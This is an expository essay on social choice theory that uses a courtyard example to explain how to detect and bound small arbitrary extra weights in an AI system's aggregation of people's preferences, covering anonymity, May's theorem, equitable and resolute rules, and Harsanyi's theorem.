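# Detecting and bounding small arbitrary partiality in an AI's aggregation of human preferences

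## What is small arbitrary partiality in an aggregator?

Social choice theory is the study of how a group turns its members' preferences into one decision. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered it with their work on voting in eighteenth-century France, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951. Its central object is the aggregator, which is any rule or system that takes many people's preferences and returns one choice or ranking. Majority voting is an aggregator, and so is an AI system that picks a meeting time for a team whose members want different times.

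An aggregator has a small arbitrary partiality if it gives some people slightly more weight than others and neither its designers nor the people affected by its decisions could defend the difference.

### Three neighbours and a courtyard

Ana, Ben and Chloe share a courtyard. The AI system that manages their building has money for one project and must choose a garden, a playground or a workshop. Each neighbour has preferences, which in their simplest form are a ranking. Ana, for example, ranks the garden first, the playground second and the workshop last. A utility is a number that represents a preference, with larger numbers for preferred options. The gaps between utilities can also show how strongly Ana prefers one option to another, which a ranking does not show.

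The full list of everyone's preferences, one entry per person, is a profile, in the usage of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Here is the neighbours' profile, on a scale that puts each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1:

| | Garden | Playground | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Total | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1 |

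One modest demand on the AI system is that it choose a Pareto efficient option, meaning one to which no available alternative is better for someone and worse for no one. All three options pass, since each is somebody's sole favourite and any switch would make that person worse off. This includes the workshop, which is the worst outcome for both Ana and Ben. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the axiom is not about fairness, since an efficient outcome can be ideal for one person and terrible for everyone else. Because all three options are efficient, something other than efficiency has to settle the choice between them.

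A common candidate is the weighted sum

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where u₁ is the first person's utility from an option, w₁ is that person's welfare weight, and the aggregator returns the option with the largest W. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, justify this form by a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that society's preferences obey the standard consistency conditions for choice under risk, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. Then society's preferences must take the form of a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem leaves the weights themselves open.

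*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several aggregators besides equal weighting, including consensus, random choice and "max-min" rules, which depend only on how the worst-off person fares. It treats them as expressions of different normative priorities. "Counting someone for more" has its plainest meaning in a weighted sum.

Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling every weight changes no choice. These ratios depend on the scale used for each person's utilities. Multiplying all of Ana's utilities by 1.01 has the same effect on W as giving her a weight of 1.01, so "equal weights" is meaningful only after someone has chosen a normalisation, the convention that puts different people's utilities on one scale. The courtyard example uses the table's 0-to-1 scale.

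### One per cent extra

With equal weights, the playground wins 1.5 to 1.3. If Ana's weight rises to 1.01 while Ben's and Chloe's stay at 1, the garden's total rises to 1.31 and the playground's to 1.502. The playground still wins, so nobody in the building would notice the change.

Suppose instead that Ben values the garden at 0.495, rather than the 0.3 shown in the table, and everything else stays the same.

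| Ben's utility from the garden | Weights (Ana, Ben, Chloe) | Garden | Playground | Workshop | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1 | Playground |
| 0.3 | 1.01, 1, 1 | 1.31 | 1.502 | 1 | Playground |
| 0.495 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.495 | 1.5 | 1 | Playground |
| 0.495 | 1.01, 1, 1 | 1.505 | 1.502 | 1 | Garden |

The choice changes in the last row. Ana's utility is 0.8 higher with the garden than with the playground, so giving her one per cent extra weight moves the comparison by 0.008 in the garden's favour, which is more than the playground's lead of 0.005. A near-tie is a decision like this one, where the equal-weight totals of two options are almost the same. The switch lowers the equal-weight total by only 0.005, but Ben loses 0.505 and Chloe loses 0.3, while Ana gains 0.8.

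The extra weight breaks anonymity. Informally, an aggregator is anonymous if its result does not change when people exchange their preferences with one another. If Ana and Ben trade utilities in the near-tie, the totals under equal weights stay at 1.495 and 1.5, and the playground wins again. Under weights of 1.01, 1 and 1, the garden won when Ana was the one who loved gardens, but after the trade it totals just under 1.5 and loses to the playground's 1.51. The same trade in the original profile does not expose the extra weight, because the playground wins there before and after.

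### Which unequal weights are arbitrary?

Partiality here is a formal notion and carries no blame by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) uses the philosopher Bernard Gert's definition, under which an agent is impartial in some respect, with regard to some group, if and only if the agent's actions in that respect don't depend on which members of the group benefit or are harmed. Because the definition is relative to a group and a respect, an AI system could be perfectly impartial between the three neighbours about the courtyard and still ignore the people next door who will hear the playground. Impartiality also doesn't guarantee good conduct. The encyclopedia gives the example of a parent who promises an heirloom to one of two sons, then flips a coin to decide which of them gets it.

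Partiality is small when the ratio between two people's weights is close to 1, though there is no sharp boundary. If Ana were a dictator, Ben's and Chloe's weights would be zero, and the garden would win in every profile where Ana wants it. One decision in which she stands alone against strong opposition would be enough to expose the dictatorship. With a weight of 1.01, Ana's extra weight gets her the garden only when the other considerations nearly balance. Those decisions look the least suspicious because a reasonable person could have gone either way.

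"Arbitrary," the hardest of the words to define, means that a weight lacks a defensible reason. Plenty of unequal treatment has such a reason and so isn't arbitrary. A weight can be arbitrary without being random. For example, an aggregator might give Ana a weight of 1.01 in every decision for no defensible reason.

A prioritarian aggregator gives priority to the worst off by adding up a transformed version of each person's utility, such as its square root, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has less. With the square root, raising a person's utility from 0.04 to 0.09 adds 0.1 to the sum, while an equal gain from 0.81 to 0.86 adds less than 0.03. This weighting is unequal, but it depends on how well off a person is, not on who they are. If Ana and Ben swapped utility levels, they would also swap weights, so the aggregator is still anonymous.

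Another reason to weight people unequally is that a decision affects some of them more than others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes, meaning how differently the options bear on their interests, not how strongly they feel about the issue. Equal votes are then appropriate when stakes are roughly equal. There is also a consequentialist argument for proportional weights. A vote records which side someone is on but not how much the outcome affects them, so a simple majority can impose a large loss on a few people for small gains to many. Weighting each vote in proportion to the voter's stake maximizes total utility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice also reports.

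Unlike a vote, a sum of utilities gives more influence to a person with more at stake, without any extra weight, provided the utilities preserve the size of people's gains and losses. The 0-to-1 scale in the courtyard example removes differences in stakes because it gives everyone the same distance between best and worst. If Chloe's window faces the courtyard and Ana's does not, someone could reasonably argue for giving Chloe a larger weight to restore the difference.

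Expertise is a more contested reason. John Stuart Mill proposed giving every educated person several votes because, he argued, the educated understand the issues better and judge them more impartially. Brighouse and Fleurbaey call the scheme unacceptable, and most readers today would agree, but Mill gave a reason that people can examine and reject. William Godwin also gave a reason when he argued in 1793 that a rescuer should pull Archbishop Fénelon from a burning building before a chambermaid. He thought the archbishop's writings would benefit thousands of readers, not that the archbishop mattered more in himself. A common way to put the distinction, from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that impartiality requires treatment as an equal, which is not always the same as equal treatment. Godwin's argument may not treat the chambermaid as an equal.

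An extra weight is reasoned if it depends on a circumstance that somebody could defend as a ground for counting a person more. Giving extra weight to whoever writes the longest message is arbitrary by this test, even though the weight depends on a circumstance rather than a name. Ana's weight of 1.01 is arbitrary if nobody can point to anything about her situation that would justify it.

### Why ask this of an AI system?

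Human officials also have slight favourites, and people mostly tolerate this. One difference is that an AI system repeats the same lean in every decision it makes. A building manager who slightly favours people like Ana affects one courtyard, and the managers of other buildings have their own leanings, which partly cancel out. If one AI system manages ten thousand courtyards, and one decision in a hundred is close enough for the extra weight to settle it, a hundred courtyards are decided wrongly, all to the benefit of the same sort of person.

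Another difference is that perhaps nobody chose the weights. Designers can choose them explicitly. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes scaling each stakeholder's preferences to a common length and then averaging them, so that each of m stakeholders gets a weight of exactly 1/m. Anyone can read that formula and object to it. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes an AI agent with several users as maximising a weighted sum of their utilities, with priority weights specified by someone outside the system. In one of its tests, a chief executive's instruction overrides a conflicting one from an engineer. The weights there are very unequal because the users have different roles.

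Language models do not usually get their behaviour from such a formula. A standard way to train them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers show people pairs of outputs and ask which is better, fit a reward score to the answers, and train the model to score highly. The method assumes a single true reward behind all the comparisons. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) observe in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that when the people comparing outputs disagree, fitting the reward score aggregates their preferences implicitly and opaquely. Wojtowicz and colleagues add that RLHF largely sidesteps how to combine preferences, and they cite research in which it gives minority groups less weight, which can happen without anyone intending it.

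Something similar can happen when a trained model serves several users at once. Yang and colleagues note that training on conversations with a single user gives a model no rule for settling conflicts between users, and suggest that models may instead favour assertive wording or roles that appear often. If Ana's messages are a little more forceful than Ben's, the model could give her preferences one per cent more weight.

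The weights of such a system are also not written down anywhere. None of a language model's billions of parameters is Ana's welfare weight. The question is still meaningful because social choice theory defines an aggregation rule as a mapping from profiles to outcomes, and different sets of instructions can produce the same mapping. Bachmann and colleagues apply this view to AI systems. They treat the system as a black box that takes an input and each stakeholder's stated preferences and returns an outcome, and they ask which axioms the mapping satisfies. A system with no explicit weights can therefore still behave as if Ana's were 1.01. It may also behave in ways that no set of weights reproduces, in which case the weighted sum is at best an approximation.

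### Detecting and bounding

If nobody can read the weights, an auditor has to infer them from the aggregator's choices. The auditor can use those choices to detect partiality, which means establishing whether there is any, and to bound it, which means working out how large it could be.

Suppose the auditor knows the neighbours' utilities but sees only what the system chooses. If the system chooses the garden in the near-tie, the auditor can tell that the weights are unequal, because equal weights would have given the playground. However, the auditor cannot tell from this choice whom the system favours. Weights of 1.01, 1 and 1 for Ana, Ben and Chloe would produce it, but so would weights of 1, 1 and 0.98, which count Chloe slightly less and treat Ana and Ben equally.

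If the system chooses the playground in the original profile, the auditor has not detected partiality but can still bound it. If Ana's weight is w and the other two weights are 1, the garden totals w + 0.3 and the playground 0.2w + 1.3. The garden would have won if w were above 1.25, so Ana's weight is at most 1.25. This bound is weak, and repeating the same easy decision would not tighten it. The playground's win in the near-tie gives a much tighter bound. The garden would have won there if w were above 1.00625, so Ana's extra weight is at most about 0.6%.

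Both bounds are one-sided, because the playground would also have won if Ana's weight had been 0.5 or zero. To bound a bias against Ana, the auditor needs other decisions in which her preferred option is narrowly ahead under equal weights and wins. Even then, a finite number of clear choices is compatible with her weight being slightly above or below equal. An auditor can therefore show that weights are unequal, but can't show that they are exactly equal, only that they are equal to within a margin that depends on how close the decisions were.

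Real audits are harder than this, partly because many AI systems give different answers to the same question on different occasions, so a single surprising choice proves little. The auditor's knowledge of the utilities is also imperfect. Suppose Ben's true utility from the garden in the near-tie is 0.505, but the auditor has recorded 0.495. The garden then wins under equal weights, 1.505 to 1.5, but the auditor's error of 0.01 makes it look as if the AI gave Ana extra weight.

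## What do anonymity axioms rule out, and what do they let through?

When Ana and Ben traded utilities in the near-tie, that was one exchange in one profile. The formal axiom covers every exchange in every profile. Write P for a profile, σ for a permutation of the people (any reshuffling of who holds which entry) and σP for the reshuffled profile. An aggregator f is anonymous if

f(σP) = f(P) for every profile P and every permutation σ.

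Checking every swap of two people's preferences is enough, because a series of swaps can produce any reshuffling. When people cast votes, the axiom simply requires that the result depend only on how many people cast each vote. An aggregator that receives only a tally, as after a secret ballot, cannot violate it.

Anonymity must hold for every profile, so a single profile in which an exchange changes the result is enough to refute it, even if that profile never comes up in practice.

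### Any extra weight that changes a choice

Ana's weight of 1.01 broke anonymity in the near-tie. Any weighted sum breaks anonymity if its unequal weights ever change a choice.

Moving utilities between people while the weights stay fixed has the same effect on W as moving the weights while the utilities stay fixed. An anonymous weighted sum must therefore choose the same option no matter which person gets which weight. For each option, we can add up W over every possible assignment of the weights. Each person holds each weight equally often, so this sum is the option's equal-weight total multiplied by a constant that is the same for every option. An option with the largest W under every assignment also has the largest sum, so it must be an equal-weight winner. If the weights ever select an option that isn't an equal-weight winner, some other assignment must change the choice, and the aggregator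 isn't anonymous.

In the near-tie, the garden leads the playground by 0.003 when Ana holds the extra one per cent, but trails by about 0.010 when Ben holds it and by 0.008 when Chloe does. On average it trails by about 0.005, the same as with equal weights.

Anonymity axioms allow unequal weights that never change a choice. Suppose the three neighbours vote for or against a single project, nobody abstains, and the side with more weight wins. With weights of 49, 49 and 2, any two neighbours outweigh the third, so this is ordinary majority voting, which is anonymous. Weights of 1.01 for Ana and 1 for each of the others also give majority voting. But if a fourth neighbour with a weight of 1 moves in, Ana's side wins every two-two split. So the size of a weight is a poor guide to how much partiality it causes, at least when people can only vote yes or no.

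Anonymity alone lets through a great deal, including an aggregator that always picks the playground, whatever anyone wants, and one that picks whichever option makes people most miserable. Getting a sensible rule requires other axioms as well.

### May's theorem

With two options, anonymity and two further conditions leave only one rule. The mathematician Kenneth May proved this in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952). Let each person's vote be 1 for the garden, −1 for the playground or 0 for indifference, and let the group's result be 1, −1 or 0, where 0 is a tie. The conditions are:

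- Anonymity: exchanging votes between people does not change the result.
- Neutrality: the rule treats the options alike. If everyone reverses their vote, the result reverses too, so f(−P) = −f(P).
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is winning or tied, and someone moves towards it while nobody moves away, it wins outright.

Majority rule is the only rule that satisfies all three. The proof starts with a profile in which equally many people support each option. Reversing every vote leaves the tally unchanged, so the result must stay the same by anonymity, but it must also reverse by neutrality. The result is therefore a tie, since only a tie is its own reverse.

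Next suppose that five people support the garden and three support the playground. If two of the garden's supporters abstained, the count would be three-three, which is a tie. If one of them then voted for the garden again, positive responsiveness would make the garden the winner, and restoring the other vote couldn't undo this. The same steps work for any lead and, by neutrality, for either option.

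Dropping any one of May's three conditions allows other rules. Without neutrality, a group can require a two-thirds majority to replace the status quo. Without positive responsiveness, it can declare a tie whenever the vote isn't unanimous. Without anonymity, it can use weighted voting, including a rule that gives Ana's vote a weight of 1.01 and everyone else's a weight of 1. That rule violates only anonymity, because it still treats the two options alike and responds whenever anyone changes their vote. An aggregator could therefore pass tests for neutrality and positive responsiveness and still give one person's vote slightly more weight.

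May's theorem applies only to two options and to votes that don't record how strongly anyone feels. With utilities or more options, many rules are both anonymous and neutral, including the equal-weight sum, the prioritarian sum and the max-min rules.

### Equal roles without anonymity

May wrote that his condition "might well be termed anonymity" and that a more usual label was equality. *Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2020) argues that a rule can treat voters equally without being anonymous. It calls a rule equitable if, for any two voters v and w, some permutation of the whole electorate puts v in w's place and never changes a result. Anonymity is stricter because it requires that every permutation leave all results unchanged.

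Their first example is a representative democracy with nine voters in three counties. Each county elects a representative by majority, and the representatives then decide by majority. Voters 1 to 5 support policy A, and voters 6 to 9 support policy B.

| | Voters 1, 2, 3 | Voters 4, 5, 6 | Voters 7, 8, 9 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original votes | A A A | A A B | B B B | A |
| Voters 5 and 9 exchange votes | A A A | A B B | B B A | B |

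Policy A has five votes in both rows, but the exchange changes the result, so the rule is not anonymous. It is still equitable. Exchanging the whole second county with the whole third county puts voter 5 in voter 9's place, and exchanging whole counties never changes a result. No voter has a special role like that of a dictator or committee chair.

Equitable rules can let small groups decide the outcome. In another of the paper's examples, each member of an organisation belongs to one "row" committee and one "column" committee. If a row committee and a column committee both unanimously support the same option, that option wins. Otherwise the majority decides. Two such pairs can never support opposing options, because every row shares a member with every column.

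If 100 people are arranged in a ten-by-ten grid, the 19 people in one full row and one full column can defeat the other 81. Only 100 of the about 1.3 × 10²⁰ possible groups of 19 consist of a complete row and a complete column, and any other group of 19 loses.

A winning coalition is a group that always gets its way when its members agree. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that, for any number of voters n, some equitable rule that is also neutral and positively responsive has a winning coalition of 2⌈√n⌉ − 1 people, where ⌈√n⌉ is √n rounded up. They also prove that no equitable rule has a winning coalition smaller than √n.

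The lower bound is easiest to see when n voters sit in a circle and rotating everyone leaves all results unchanged. If a group S always wins, so does the group k seats further round. The two groups must share a member, since otherwise they could vote for opposite options and both would have to win. So for every k, S has two members exactly k seats apart. Each ordered pair of members accounts for only one of the n rotations, and there are |S|² pairs, so |S|² is at least n. In an electorate of 140 million, the bound is nearly 12,000 people.

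Under rules like these, nobody has a reason to prefer one seat in the grid to another before anyone knows how the votes will fall. If everyone votes at random, each person is equally likely to cast the deciding vote, so an audit of each person's average influence would find nothing wrong. But if the designer knows who wants what, assigning people to seats can decide the outcome, much as drawing county boundaries can. Bartholdi and colleagues treat this manipulation as a separate question from equity. The two seem hard to separate when looking for arbitrary partiality, because the favouritism may lie in how people are assigned to seats.

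Equity does exclude the simplest kind of favouritism, giving someone extra weight in a sum. The averaging argument for weighted sums works even if we average only over the permutations that leave an equitable rule's results unchanged. Those permutations can move anyone into anyone else's place, so everyone still has the same average weight. An equitable weighted sum must therefore make the same choices as an equal-weight sum, and Ana's weight of 1.01 fails this weaker test too. Equity still allows power that depends on combinations of people.

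Even that power disappears if the symmetry extends to small groups. Suppose that, for any two ordered lists of six voters, some harmless permutation moves the first list into the places of the second, in order. Then no winning coalition contains less than half the electorate, and majority rule is again the only neutral and positively responsive rule.

### When one option has to win

May's theorem allows ties, but the courtyard system can pay for only one project. Requiring a rule to be resolute, meaning that it picks a single winner in every profile, creates a conflict between anonymity and neutrality.

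Suppose that only Ana and Ben vote, that Ana prefers the garden and Ben the playground, and that the system picks the garden. If both reverse their preferences, so that Ana prefers the playground and Ben the garden, neutrality requires the playground to win. But each option still has one vote, so anonymity requires the garden to win again. The same contradiction follows if the system initially picks the playground. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) gives this proof, which is old and considered folklore.

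In practice, people avoid the problem by giving up one of the axioms. Breaking ties by a fixed order of options, such as "the garden wins ties", violates neutrality, while breaking them by one fixed person's preference violates anonymity. Giving that person a small extra weight approaches the second rule as the extra weight shrinks toward zero. If Ana's weight is 1.000000001, she will hardly ever overturn a decision with a clear equal-weight winner, but she will decide every exact tie between two options unless she is indifferent.

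*Anonymous, neutral, and resolute social choice revisited* (Ozkes and Sanver, 2020) reports a result by the economist Hervé Moulin: a rule for n voters who rank m options can be anonymous, neutral and resolute if and only if m is not a sum of divisors of n greater than 1 (repeats allowed). If the rule must also be Pareto efficient, the stricter condition is that n has no prime divisor less than or equal to m.

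| Voters | Options | Anonymous, neutral and resolute? | Also Pareto efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 3 | 2 | Possible | Possible |
| 3 | 3 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 3 | 4 | Possible | Impossible |
| 5 | 4 | Possible | Possible |
| 6 | 2 or more | Impossible | Impossible |

Divisors matter because they make symmetrical disagreements possible. For example, with six voters and five options, the options can be split into a ring of two and a ring of three, and both 2 and 3 divide 6. Starting from any ranking, replacing each option with the next one in its ring gives a new ranking. Repeating this produces six different rankings before the first one returns, so each voter can be given a different one. Making the same replacement in every voter's ranking then produces the same six rankings, held by different voters. Anonymity requires the winner to stay the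 same, but neutrality requires it to change to the next option in its ring, and the winner can't do both.

An anonymous, neutral and resolute rule may have to choose the option everyone likes least, which Pareto efficiency forbids. Suppose three voters rank the garden, playground and workshop in a cycle, so that each option is first for one voter, second for another and third for the remaining one, and all three voters put a car park last. Moving the first three options around the cycle only changes which voter has which ranking, so the rule can't single out one of them and has to choose the car park. This is an extreme case of a result by Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly, which Ozkes and Sanver also report. When there are more options than the smallest prime divisor of the number of voters, such a rule must sometimes choose an option from the bottom half of everyone's ranking.

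Ozkes and Sanver suggest relaxing neutrality to consequential neutrality, which requires only that every option win in the same number of profiles. This works well with two voters and three options. The rule can settle ties in a circle, so that the garden beats the playground, the playground beats the workshop and the workshop beats the garden. With two voters and two options, it gives absurd results. Anonymity forces the two split profiles to have the same winner, say the garden, so the playground must win both unanimous profiles, including the one in which both voters want the garden.

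With three voters and three options, there are 216 possible profiles, and in the 12 that form a cycle, choosing a single winner violates anonymity or neutrality. This conflict becomes much rarer in large groups if the tie-breaking is good. In *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, Xia (2020) supposes that an adversary chooses everyone's underlying preferences and that independent random noise then affects each person's reported ranking. The number of options m stays fixed while the number of voters n grows. Xia studies scoring rules, which award points for each position in a ranking, under a broad class of noise models that includes completely random rankings. If a fixed order of options or a fixed person settles ties, the worst-case chance of violating anonymity or neutrality can shrink only as fast as n^(−1/2). A better tie-breaking method reduces it to at most the order of n^(−m!/4).

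With four options that exponent is −6, so a hundredfold increase in voters cuts the first rate by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 10¹². The gap exists because most ties are not perfectly symmetrical. Xia's method considers only rankings whose number of supporters no other ranking shares, and breaks the tie using the most popular of them. Suppose four people vote, and the garden and the playground each get two first places. Both garden supporters put the playground second, but the playground's supporters disagree about what should come second. The garden supporters' shared ranking is then the only one with two backers, so the garden wins without any list of favoured people or options.

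This idea extends to what Xia calls a most equitable rule, which satisfies both axioms in every profile where any resolute rule could. The 2022 paper proves that such rules exist for a wide range of ballots and decisions, and they are optimal whatever the distribution of preferences. *Computing Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2024) adds algorithms that return a winner and a flag showing whether the rule met both axioms in that profile. If it didn't, no other resolute rule could have. An AI system with such a flag could separate decisions in which arbitrariness was unavoidable from those in which it was a choice. The large-group rates are less reassuring for a system that serves three neighbours.

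The same problem arises when the things to be ranked are people. Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, shows that if the available information is symmetrical between two tied competitors in even one possible case, no rule that always produces a strict ranking can treat all competitors alike. The rule has to use something outside that information, such as a coin flip or alphabetical order. If Ana and Ben have equal claims to use the workshop first, alphabetical order puts Ana first every week, while a weekly coin flip would at least spread the advantage between them.

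### Comparing who gets what

The permutations discussed so far apply to what people want, but they can also apply to what people get. If two distributions contain the same utilities but assign them to different people, an anonymous evaluation ranks them equally. Combining this with Pareto efficiency gives the Suppes-Sen principle, named after the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who set out the idea in *Some formal models of grading principles* (1966), and the economist Amartya Sen.

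Under this principle, distribution x is at least as good as distribution y if some rearrangement of x gives every person at least as much as y does. It is better if the rearrangement also gives someone more. Nobody has to search through the rearrangements. As Saposnik (1983) shows in *On evaluating income distributions*, it is equivalent to sort both distributions from lowest to highest and compare them place by place. Here are the three projects in the original courtyard profile:

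| | Ana, Ben, Chloe | Sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Garden | 1, 0.3, 0 | 0, 0.3, 1 |
| Playground | 0.2, 1, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3, 1 |
| Workshop | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

Pareto efficiency does not rank the three, but the Suppes-Sen principle ranks the playground first, the garden second and the workshop last, without adding up anyone's gains and losses.

It does not rank the two options in the near-tie. The garden's sorted utilities are 0, 0.495 and 1, and the playground's are 0.2, 0.3 and 1, so the playground is higher in the first position and the garden in the second. Anonymous rules can disagree here. Adding up plain utilities favours the playground, 1.5 to 1.495, while adding up their squares favours the garden, 1.245 to 1.13, and neither rule favours anybody by name. An auditor who sees the system choose the garden has therefore found unequal weights only if the system adds up plain utilities.

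Violations of the Suppes-Sen principle are better evidence, because they don't depend on that assumption. Suppose the system must choose between a pond, which gives Ana, Ben and Chloe utilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, and a set of swings, which gives them 0.4, 0.904 and 0.5. When each option's utilities are sorted, the two lower values are the same and the highest is slightly greater for the swings. But if the system gives Ana a weight of 1.01 and the others a weight of 1, it chooses the pond, with a weighted total of 1.809 against 1.808. No evaluation of these utilities that is both anonymous and Paretian ranks the pond above the swings, whether it is utilitarian, prioritarian or something else. The auditor does need to know that Ben's 0.904 is really more than Ana's 0.9, which is hard to establish because the two numbers come from different people.

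When the population is finite, an equal-weight sum satisfies both anonymity and Pareto efficiency. In an infinite population the two axioms conflict. Suppose infinitely many people have utility 1 and infinitely many have utility 0, and one person rises from 0 to 1. By Pareto the new distribution is better, but it is also a rearrangement of the old one, so full anonymity makes them equally good. Economists who study fairness between generations therefore usually require indifference only to rearrangements of finitely many people. Even then, Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no continuous ranking satisfies both axioms when utilities range from 0 to 1, as Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020) recount in *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto*. Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, dropped continuity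 and found that no numerical welfare function satisfies both, even if each generation can have only two utility levels. Rankings that satisfy both do exist, but later work proved that nobody can describe one explicitly. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, weaken Pareto so that a change must count as an improvement only when no generation loses and all but finitely many gain. A numerical function then exists exactly when the set of attainable utility levels contains no subset ordered like the integers, running on without end in both directions.

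### What a name-blind aggregator can still favour

Hiding people's names from an AI system is the easiest way to make it anonymous, but this does less than it seems to, partly because it leaves open what counts as a person's entry in the profile. Take the earlier case of a system that favours forceful messages, such as Ana's. If an entry is the whole message, the system is anonymous, because swapping Ana's and Ben's messages doesn't change the result. If an entry is only the preference the message expresses, the test is to have Ana argue for Ben's favourite in her own style and Ben argue for hers in his, which can change the result. An auditor who only swaps the names on the two messages would miss this problem.

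Partiality can also enter through the options. Consider a system that gives everyone a weight of exactly 1 but adds 0.01 to the garden's total. This table compares it, in the near-tie, with the system that gives Ana a weight of 1.01 and with one that has no bias at all:

| | Near-tie | Ana and Ben exchange preferences | Garden and playground exchange places in everyone's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
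| Equal weights | Playground | Playground | Garden |
| Ana's weight is 1.01 | Garden | Playground | Playground |
| Garden gets 0.01 extra | Garden | Garden | Garden |

Ana's extra weight shows up only when we exchange people, and the garden's bonus only when we exchange options. The system with the bonus therefore satisfies anonymity but violates neutrality.

A bias towards gardens is also a bias towards the people who like them. Suppose that 70% of older residents and 40% of younger ones prefer gardens to playgrounds. Across ten thousand courtyards, the bonus will settle close decisions in favour of older residents more often than younger ones, even though the system has no data on age. The bonus can help a particular person as much as extra weight would, as in the near-tie, where a garden bonus of 0.008 does as much for Ana as one per cent extra weight. But an older resident who wants a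 playground loses from the bonus and would gain from extra weight for older residents.

Some failures of neutrality are justified. A garden may be cheaper than a playground, and many organisations deliberately make it hard to change their constitutions. The options in an election may be little more than names on a ballot, but the options an AI system chooses between usually differ in ways it ought to consider. As with people's weights, the garden's 0.01 bonus is arbitrary only if nobody can defend it. Finding such a bonus requires either a test that swaps the options or a comparison of how often different groups get what they want in close decisions.

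## Does Pareto efficiency limit how partial an aggregator can be?

Pareto efficiency barely limits how partial an aggregator can be. In the original courtyard profile, the garden and the workshop are both efficient choices. With the other two weights at 1, Ana gets the garden once her weight passes 1.25, and Chloe gets the workshop once hers passes about 1.71.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, put forward the theorem behind the weighted sum as a foundation for utilitarianism. In its exact form, it concerns preferences over lotteries, such as a 70% chance of the garden and a 30% chance of the playground. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state it with three assumptions:

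- Expected utility: each person's preferences, and society's, obey the standard axioms for choice under risk. Each can then be represented by a utility function for which the value of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes.
- Strong Pareto: if everyone finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q, so does society. If someone also strictly prefers p, society strictly prefers p.
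- Independent Prospects: for each person, there is a pair of lotteries between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent.

Whichever such utility functions v₁, …, vₙ we pick for the people and v₀ for society, there are then unique positive weights and a unique constant c such that, for every lottery p,

v₀(p) = w₁v₁(p) + w₂v₂(p) + … + wₙvₙ(p) + c.

Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) recounts, and later writers supplied several other proofs. The one in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) uses a fact from linear algebra: if a linear function is zero wherever several other linear functions are all zero, it is a weighted sum of them. Here the functions are the differences in each person's utility, and in society's, between any two lotteries. If every individual difference is zero,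 everyone is indifferent, so Strong Pareto makes society indifferent too, and society's difference is also zero. Expected utility makes all these differences linear, so society's difference is a weighted sum of the individual ones. The constant c only adjusts for where each scale starts.

Only Ana has a preference between the two lotteries in her pair, so society's utility difference between them is her weight times her own utility difference. By Strong Pareto, society must prefer the lottery she prefers, so her weight is positive. Dividing society's difference by hers gives the weight's exact value.

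How partial an aggregator can be depends on the Pareto condition. If the aggregator only has to be indifferent between two lotteries when everyone is, weights can have any sign, and it could work against Ben by giving him a weight of −1. If it only has to prefer one lottery to another when everyone strictly does, weights can't be negative but can be zero, so Ana could be a dictator. Strong Pareto requires every weight to be positive.

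Without Independent Prospects, the weights may not be unique. If Ana and Ben have identical utilities, weights of 1 and 1 produce the same ranking as 1.5 and 0.5, or even 3 and −1. Strong Pareto still guarantees that some set of all-positive weights produces the ranking. No audit of choices could detect partiality between two people who always want the same thing equally strongly, but that partiality would not affect what either gets.

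The proof also shows why the theorem doesn't make the weights equal. It fixes each person's weight using a pair of lotteries between which everyone else is indifferent, so it never sets Ana's interests against Ben's. Strong Pareto has no consequences for pairs of lotteries on which people disagree, which is where partiality matters.

Deriving equal weights requires a further assumption about conflict. Karni and Weymark require society to be indifferent when two people have opposing preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. If Ana would gain d from a change and Ben would lose d, then w₁d = w₂d, so the weights are equal. They measure strength of preference on a 0-to-1 scale and acknowledge that using this scale to compare people is a moral judgement.

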